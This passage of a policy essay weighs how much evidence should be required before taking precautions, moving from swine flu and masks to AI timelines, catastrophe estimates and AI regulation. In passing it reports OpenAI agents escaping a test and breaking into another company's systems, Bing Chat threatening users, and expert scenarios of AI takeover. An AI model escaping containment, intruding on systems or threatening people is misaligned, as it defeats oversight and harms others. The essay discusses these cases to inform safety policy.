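Suppose also that 1% of infected people die, three weeks after catching the virus. On the day the country records 10 deaths, the people who died caught the virus when there were 1,000 new infections a day, and there are now 64,000 a day. Fewer than 60 people have died so far, but more than 3,000 will die even if nobody else catches it. Deaths from asbestos also lagged behind exposure, but by decades.

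Waiting can also make restrictions last longer. If infections quadruple in a week and a lockdown then halves them every two weeks, it takes four weeks to return to the earlier level. A government that hesitates because restrictions are expensive may therefore need more of them. Waiting for new evidence has little value unless that evidence will arrive within days.

The inquiry's estimate implies slower growth than this. If a week's delay roughly doubled deaths, infections were in effect doubling about once a week. Growth was probably slower because people were already changing their behaviour before the lockdown.

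This arithmetic applies only once an infection is spreading. By March 1976, investigators had searched for swine flu outside Fort Dix and found no sign that it was spreading there. By February 2020, scientists knew that the coronavirus was spreading from country to country. This difference is the best reason to think that waiting was more defensible in 1976 than in 2020.

### Masks and airborne spread

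Masks cost far less than a lockdown, and the debate over them was more directly about how much evidence to require before acting. In early April 2020 the WHO advised that there was no evidence that wearing masks in the community could protect healthy people from respiratory viruses. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that month in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that governments should apply the precautionary principle and encourage masks anyway. They argued that masks were cheap and even limited protection could save lives.

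Small effects can matter a great deal while an epidemic is growing. If a measure prevents 10% of transmission, then after ten rounds of infection there will be about 35% as many new cases as without it.

Critics including Graham Martin and Robert Dingwall answered that the precautionary principle applied to masks as well. People might feel protected and take more risks, for example, or masks might cause social harms that nobody had studied. Greenhalgh responded that there was little evidence for such harms. She was asking for better evidence of harm than she had of benefit, which was reasonable because a government can quickly withdraw its advice on masks if it proves mistaken. In June 2020, the WHO began to recommend masks for the public in some settings.

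Later trials of masks didn't settle the matter. In Denmark, 1.8% of people advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. That result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 23% increase, and the trial did not test whether masks protect other people. In Bangladesh, researchers promoted masks in a trial covering 600 villages. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and infections with symptoms fell by about 9%.

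Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, concluded in a 2023 review of trials that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to the spread of respiratory illness. Its editor-in-chief then explained that the results were inconclusive and did not show that masks don't work. Most such trials test the effect of *encouraging* people to wear masks, and many people don't follow the advice. The evidence now supports a small benefit at best from promoting masks, which may still be worth having when it takes little money or effort.

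The WHO had a weaker case for its position on airborne spread. In March 2020 it announced as a "FACT" that Covid-19 was not airborne, because it thought the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. That July, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton to recognise that people could also catch the virus from tiny particles lingering in indoor air. The WHO did not clearly accept this in its public guidance until 2021. In March 2020 it could fairly have said that airborne spread was unproven, but nobody had shown that it wasn't happening. Opening windows would have been an easy precaution in the meantime.

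### How often is precaution a mistake?

Critics of the precautionary principle often say it leads to needless regulation. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples. They found 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four of them to be real. These were the swine flu programme, an American warning label for the sweetener saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

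Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a mistaken regulation only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not what they had suspected. They classified about a third of the 88 cases as real risks. They rejected another third, including brain cancer from mobile phones, because scientists had not yet settled the question. They also left out the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism because, although large studies had found no link, no government had restricted the vaccine. Other cases failed because critics had considered only some of the dangers, or because the precaution would have created a new risk.

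Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that many of the supposedly real risks were highly uncertain, and that nobody had shown any actual or potential harm from them. He argues that Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can count a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms.

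Cox's abstract objection doesn't show how many false alarms the review missed, but the unsettled cases alone could change the result. If half of the 29 or so unsettled risks turn out not to exist, the number of false alarms rises from 4 to about 18. It is also very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Leaving out alarms that didn't lead to regulation also hides some of the damage. For example, many British parents refused the MMR vaccine even though the government kept recommending it.

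Even if done perfectly, this review couldn't measure how often precautions are mistaken, because it started from a list of alleged mistakes. Measuring that would require checking how every precaution of a certain kind turned out, such as every chemical restriction one country imposed in a decade. Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusions that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that the fear of them is misplaced. Even a high rate of false alarms need not be a problem, as shown by the council that grits its roads unnecessarily seven times out of eight.

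### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

In 1976, some CDC staff worried that people would accuse them of crying wolf. The programme did hurt the agency's reputation in Washington. Sencer lost his job in February 1977, and when the health department proposed a much smaller influenza programme a year later, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

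The effect on the public is less clear. After the Pittsburgh deaths, fewer people said they intended to be vaccinated, but weekly injections rose from 2.4 million that week to 6.4 million in mid-November as more states started their programmes. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the lasting effect on public attitudes was probably small, but noted that nobody had good information about it.

Weather warnings provide better evidence. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

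Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the idea directly in 2015. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

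Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give Ford a probability. If Ford had told the public in March 1976 that there was perhaps a one in ten chance of a pandemic, and that he would review the plan in July, he could have cancelled the injections that summer without admitting a mistake.

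## What follows from not knowing when advanced AI will arrive?

If nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, it could arrive soon, so not knowing the date is a poor reason to delay preparing. How early to start depends mainly on how long the preparations take and how much warning people will get. AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) are most useful when they spread probability over many years instead of naming one, because safeguards have to be ready in case AI arrives before the most likely date.

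### When do forecasters expect advanced AI?

Estimates differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by "advanced AI". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a panel questioned in April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some of the newest figures, from 10 November 2026, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

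| Forecasters | What they were forecasting | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every possible task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |
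| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher" | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues consider AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes developers don't deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

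The panel's central estimate of 2050 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, the panel's name for this kind of AI) assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. So even experts with a central estimate of 2050 think there is about a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years.

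These forecasts have also changed a lot. The researchers' forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the figure from a similar survey a year before. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was likely.

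The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because AI was helping with the research. Under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so much of the change came from one very uncertain estimate.

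Forecasts that shift this quickly could be wrong in either direction, like the ozone estimates of the early 1980s. Recently, most have underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026.

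The researchers surveyed for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* did no better on mathematics. According to Todd, their median estimate in December 2024 was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

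Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

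### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Many AI researchers no longer call a catastrophe improbable. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he adds that he doesn't mean the figure to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve before it is too late to change course.

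Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, was nearly as pessimistic in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them. A week later, in an interview published by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

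Other estimates span almost the whole range. Klainerman writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

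The people journalists quote aren't a random sample of experts either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone could expect that and still see a 10% chance of disaster, but the result suggests that most of the panel don't share Irving's view. Still, worry about AI isn't limited to a few prominent people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

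Some critics reject the idea of AI doom. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't explain Christiano's view well, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and wants AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which is useful because someone can support careful testing without expecting the end of the world.

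### The argument for waiting

People who want to wait because the date is unknown are usually relying on several claims at once:

1. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.
2. There is therefore no reason to expect it soon.
3. The date will become clearer as it gets closer.
4. There will still be enough time to prepare.
5. Preparing later will be cheaper or better directed than preparing now.

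Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but that doesn't mean it is far off. Someone certain that it would arrive in 2050 could safely do nothing for years, but an expert for whom 2050 is only a central estimate can't, because of the 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. For the same central estimate, more uncertainty makes waiting more dangerous.

The arrival date of advanced AI may well become clearer, as it did for Lifland and colleagues in November, but this helps only if there is still time to finish the preparations.

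Suppose safeguards take four years to build, and advanced AI has a 15% chance of arriving within four years and a 25% chance of arriving within six. Starting now leaves a 15% chance that AI arrives before the safeguards are ready, and waiting two years raises that chance to 25%.

Suppose that preparing for advanced AI takes four years, and that a government waits to start until it sees a clear sign, which comes one year before AI arrives. The government will still have three years of work left when AI arrives, whether that is in 2030 or 2060. In general, if the work takes *L* years and the sign comes *w* years ahead, waiting for the sign fails whenever *L* is greater than *w*.

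A society that waited for an ideal warning sign would be only as well prepared as one that started now. If AI arrives within four years, no future sign can come four years before it, so the 15% chance of being unready remains. Waiting can save money, but it can't leave a society better prepared unless people learn how to improve the safeguards in the meantime.

Real lead times vary a lot. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop rivals from stealing their models and methods. Fixing it would take at least months, possibly six to 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano also sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right on both counts and the work takes a full year, companies that start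 today still have a one in three chance of finishing too late. He admits his view is not widely held.

Nobody knows how long other safeguards will take to develop. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The work could take two years or 20, and people who expect it to be quick need evidence as much as people who expect advanced AI soon.

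### What does starting early cost?

Starting early will usually turn out to have made no difference. In the example, starting now instead of in two years matters only if AI arrives between four and six years from now, which has a 10% chance. Otherwise, AI arrives either too soon for both plans or late enough that both are ready. People who start early can therefore expect critics to point out later that they could have waited.

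The head start can still be worthwhile. Suppose being unready leads to catastrophe one time in ten. Starting now then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so it is worth up to 1% of the losses a catastrophe would cause. That would easily justify most research and security work. It might not justify a long pause in AI development, which would delay new medicines and other benefits and might let less careful developers catch up.

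Early work can also be aimed at the wrong systems. Suppose safeguards designed now have a 50% chance of being useless because advanced AI turns out differently from what their designers expected, and two more years of watching AI develop would cut this to 20%. If work starts now, there is a 15% chance that AI arrives before the safeguards are ready and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that they don't work, so the total chance of being unready is 57.5%. Waiting two years raises the chance of running out of time to 25% but lowers the total to 40%, so waiting is better in this case.

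The best argument for delay depends on people learning as much by waiting as they would by working. Designers often find out that a safeguard is wrong by trying to build it, and they can then change direction. Christiano's method of training AI from human feedback was early safety work that proved useful. Researchers first tested it on simple games and simulated robots, and developers later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. It also helped make chatbots commercially successful, so early safety research can bring advanced AI closer as well as prepare for it.

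Measures that don't depend on how the AI works are much less likely to be designed for the wrong system. Protecting models from theft and keeping the ability to shut down a training run will probably be useful to a company whatever it builds next. Someone who thinks it is too early to design controls for superintelligence can support these steps today without contradiction.

### Will there be an unmistakable sign?

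In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign would persuade everyone that it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

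Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works more by making it socially acceptable to leave than by telling people there is a fire. Everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expected many signs that advanced AI was coming, but none that would make acting socially acceptable in the same way. Experts would keep pointing to things AI couldn't yet do, and could call worry premature until very late.

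Experts can think a breakthrough is distant shortly before they achieve it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was about 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples don't show that such errors are typical, and experts have also erred in the other direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

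Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky supposed, and argued that alarms also matter because they are evidence of a fire. Participants who stayed in the smoky room often said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or something else harmless, so the calm of the others may have changed what they believed. Grace also pointed out that alarms come in degrees, since an open letter or a survey of experts can make it easier to take a risk seriously without proving it is real. People have also acted on other dangers without an unmistakable alarm, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole.

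Events in 2026 partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. Christiano told his Toronto audience that "we have seen roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before a disaster, and a group of forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's estimate. These were partial alarms of the kind Grace described, and some people responded to them. But critics such as Ball remain unpersuaded by the same evidence, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Waiting for a sign that convinces every expert means demanding a unanimity that this evidence has not produced.

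The METR estimate also came late. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the estimate came about two to 14 months before that. That might be enough time to improve security, but not to finish a four-year programme.

Governments could instead agree in advance on a trigger for action. For example, they could require certain precautions once AI makes AI research progress twice as fast as it used to. The 1976 swine flu programme had no such trigger. But the measurement would have to be precise enough to show whether the threshold had been reached, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would have left that unclear.

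### Can anyone put a probability on AI risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs a basis that other people can check. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. No past cases resemble extinction caused by AI, and no established theory predicts how likely it is. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which they think governments shouldn't treat as a measurement.

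A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That would occur 37% of the time if every forecast were right, and almost always if the true chance of each disaster were 0.01%. We would need several hundred similar forecasts to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

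The evidence for short timelines also has serious weaknesses, as the people who use it admit. Many forecasts rely on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for one leading model, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting coding automation from time horizons "has huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding.

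In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They oppose drastic restrictions justified by speculative probabilities, but they favour government policies that work under many possible futures, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, reporting of AI accidents and research to reduce the uncertainty.

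Both works were published before the advances of 2026, which only partly support their position. The lack of large effects on GDP and employment fits their view that adoption is slow. But AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, and slow adoption may not offer much protection. Christiano argues that an AI trained entirely inside a developer's data centre could become too capable for people to control, so the danger could arrive before most businesses change how they work.

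Defenders of numerical estimates reply that even a rough one is better than none, because leaving out a risk amounts to treating it as zero. Weak evidence that advanced AI will arrive early isn't evidence that it will arrive late, and people who expect it in 2060 can't check their forecast any better than people who expect it in 2027.

That reply is sound, but it doesn't make every estimate informative. Irving uses 50% to express that important arguments are unresolved, which doesn't make both answers equally likely. Enke and Graeber found that people who are unsure how to answer tend to give estimates closer to even odds. Irving has reasons for his figure, but a reader who doubts those reasons should examine them rather than treat the 50% as a measurement.

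People who disagree about the numbers can still agree on many decisions. If a precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, both the median superforecaster and the median AI expert of 2022 should support it, along with Hinton, Amodei, Irving and Christiano. Better security at AI companies may well be such a precaution, particularly since it also protects them from ordinary thieves. If a measure is worthwhile only above 5%, they would disagree about it.

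A long pause in AI development could easily be in that position. Irving and Lifland and colleagues want a pause now, and no policy that works in every future can replace it if they are right about the danger. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a pause would sacrifice a great deal and prevent very little harm.

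## How much proof have governments and AI companies asked for before acting?

Governments have usually wanted strong evidence before restricting what AI developers may do, but have required them to disclose information on weaker evidence. Some companies have gone further and added safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was harmless. The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to demand more evidence that its models are safe, but OpenAI wrote most of the new rules itself and can change them.

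The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) says governments face an evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Even a careful summary of the evidence soon goes out of date. In a report covering research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems. The break-in ended within days, so the judgement may still have been correct, but an official who relied on the report that month would have been using evidence at least seven months old.

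Deciding when to act is a real dilemma, but it is less difficult than a choice between acting and waiting because governments can start with small, reversible steps, as Harris recommends for environmental risks. Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, so how soon it appears depends partly on what the law requires them to look for and report.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he wrote that any California rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

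Those two positions are compatible only if evidence short of a catastrophe can be enough. Newsom said he wanted an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing, but he did not say what result would persuade him to sign a similar bill. He did ask three academics to study the question, so his position is closer to an ordinary request for evidence than to a demand for certainty.

Much of Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was that it picked out models by how much money and computing power developers had spent on them. He argued that this would miss a small model that was dangerous and burden harmless uses of a large one. Developments over the next few months partly supported him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study he had asked for, reported that developers were getting better results by using more computing power when a model answers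 questions, and needed less of it to build a model of a given quality. A cutoff based on computing power and set in 2024 would have missed a growing number of capable models unless officials kept updating it.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it had no basis in evidence. In his reply, which the California State Senate published, he also complained that AI companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable.

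Some of the bill's opponents had asked for more proof than Newsom did. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Their objection comes close to Judge Wilkey's demand, in the leaded petrol case, for proof of harm that had already happened.

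### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. This is reasonable for such measures, since an expensive measure needs stronger evidence to justify it than a cheap one. But Casper and colleagues worried that people would apply the same standard to every measure, including those that would supply the missing evidence.

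Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules about what developers may do with AI and rules about how developers work, including what they must record and disclose. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient restricts what companies may sell, while a nutrition label only makes them tell customers what is in the product. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

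In a version of the earlier example that illustrates their point, a harm has a 10% chance of being real and a precaution against it costs 4. A government that waits a year for research with a one in four chance of settling the question will spend 3.1 on precautions on average, because it usually has to pay the 4 without knowing whether the harm is real. If the research is certain to settle the question, average spending falls to 0.4. A reporting rule that raised the chance of an answer from one in four to certainty would therefore be worth up to 2.7 to a government that intended to wait anyway, and a rule that raised it to one in two would be worth 0.9.

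Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI rules that governments could pursue without first deciding which AI risks are real. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, let outsiders test the models, and report serious incidents. They could also protect employees who expose violations.

Without rules requiring them to document risks, AI companies have reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may later help someone sue the company. If every developer had to document risks, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for doing so.

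Outside researchers who want to find out whether criminals could misuse a model may have to get around its safeguards, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for protection from bans and lawsuits for researchers who do this in good faith.

The two kinds of rule can overlap. If a company can't release a model until an outside tester has finished a report, a slow tester restricts the company as effectively as a ban would. Critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. That is a good answer, but lawmakers can misread information, and companies can reasonably worry that they will.

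Newsom's advisers, Bommasani and colleagues, reached a similar position in June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill, but recommended more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also argued that evidence should include simulations, attempts to make models misbehave and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

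The nuclear comparison is a good reply to Lofgren's standard, but it is a poor guide to AI because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a more advanced AI model will do. Simulations and tests of AI are still evidence, but people can reasonably disagree about how much evidence they provide.

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

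### Is the AI industry like the tobacco industry?

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the manufactured doubt of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote three calls for more evidence before the government acts and ask readers to guess the sources. The quotes came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer arguing against climate policy in 1990, and members of Congress writing about AI in 2024.

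The statements sound alike, but a justified request for evidence would sound like them too, as the oil industry's did in the benzene case. Casper and colleagues end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because waiting is sometimes worthwhile.

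The two industries also differ. By 1965 the evidence against smoking was strong, but there is no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the dangers of their product, while the heads of several AI companies have warned about theirs. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco comparison, but say they don't assume AI companies share tobacco companies' motives.

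The comparison with tobacco is more useful as a warning that companies can hold evidence outsiders lack. Tobacco companies had their own research on the dangers of smoking, and AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else does. That is a reason to require developers to disclose what they know, even if every company is honest.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 call for evidence had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't affect its argument, which readers can check for themselves.

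*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested some critics' suggestion that AI companies try to overwhelm regulators with technical studies. It analysed the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on American AI policy. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites, and only individuals cited less.

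Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't dominate the debate through public comments alone, though they can also lobby officials and talk to the press. They see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses cite. That is a fair criticism of any company that calls for evidence but cites little, but their sample of businesses is much broader than the few companies that build the most advanced models. Counting citations also doesn't measure the quality of the sources.

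### The case against precautionary AI rules

The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older technology. Suppose a criminal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding with a search engine and a 3 in 1,000 chance with a chatbot. A rule for chatbots should aim to reduce the 2 in 1,000 that the chatbot adds.

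Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but Casado's position leaves open when it would be measured, because existing law may not require anyone to do it. The position would be more persuasive if it included a date by which developers had to produce the measurements.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on AI catastrophe. They also argue that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. He argues that when a new technology carries a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, governments should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

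Tokson is right that uncertainty alone shouldn't rule out regulation. But his own rule has the problem Sunstein identified, because strict AI rules can have bad worst cases too. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if it sacrificed more than it saved, so he also needs some estimate of the benefits and risks. The objection from liberty is strongest against rules that ban research or software, and much weaker against a duty to report that an AI system has broken into somebody's computers.

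Another objection is that badly designed early rules can do damage. Newsom thought SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security". Bommasani and colleagues warn against requirements that favour large companies over new ones. If complying costs $2 million a year, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a company with ten employees may have to close.

Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, but then they miss the small, dangerous models that Newsom was worried about. Casper and colleagues accept that size is a poor measure of danger. They would still use it to decide who has to register a model, because a mistake would only mean unnecessary paperwork, but size would be a much worse way to decide which models to ban.

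### Safeguards without proof of danger

By 2025 several AI companies had promised to take specific precautions if their models became able to do certain dangerous things. Under such a plan, the company names the ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to safeguards if the model has it. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the plan, because it doesn't require the safeguards until tests find the ability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025.

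A model's test results are often ambiguous, so it matters a lot what the company does when it can't tell whether the model needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic had said it would use stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues say that several companies made similar decisions that year.

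This moved the burden of proof. Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help a novice build a weapon, and its tests would detect that ability 70% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance is still about 7%. On that evidence, a company that requires proof of danger would release the model without extra safeguards, while a company that skips them only when the chance is below 1% would add them.

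The second policy is reasonable because the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. The safeguards cost money and sometimes block a harmless question, but people can still use the model. Refusing to release any model with a 7% chance of being dangerous would need a stronger justification.

Google allowed a margin for error by setting an "early warning" level for hacking ability below the level it considered critical. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the early warning level in 2025, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. An early warning gives a company some time to prepare safeguards, which is useful when they take longer to build than the next model.

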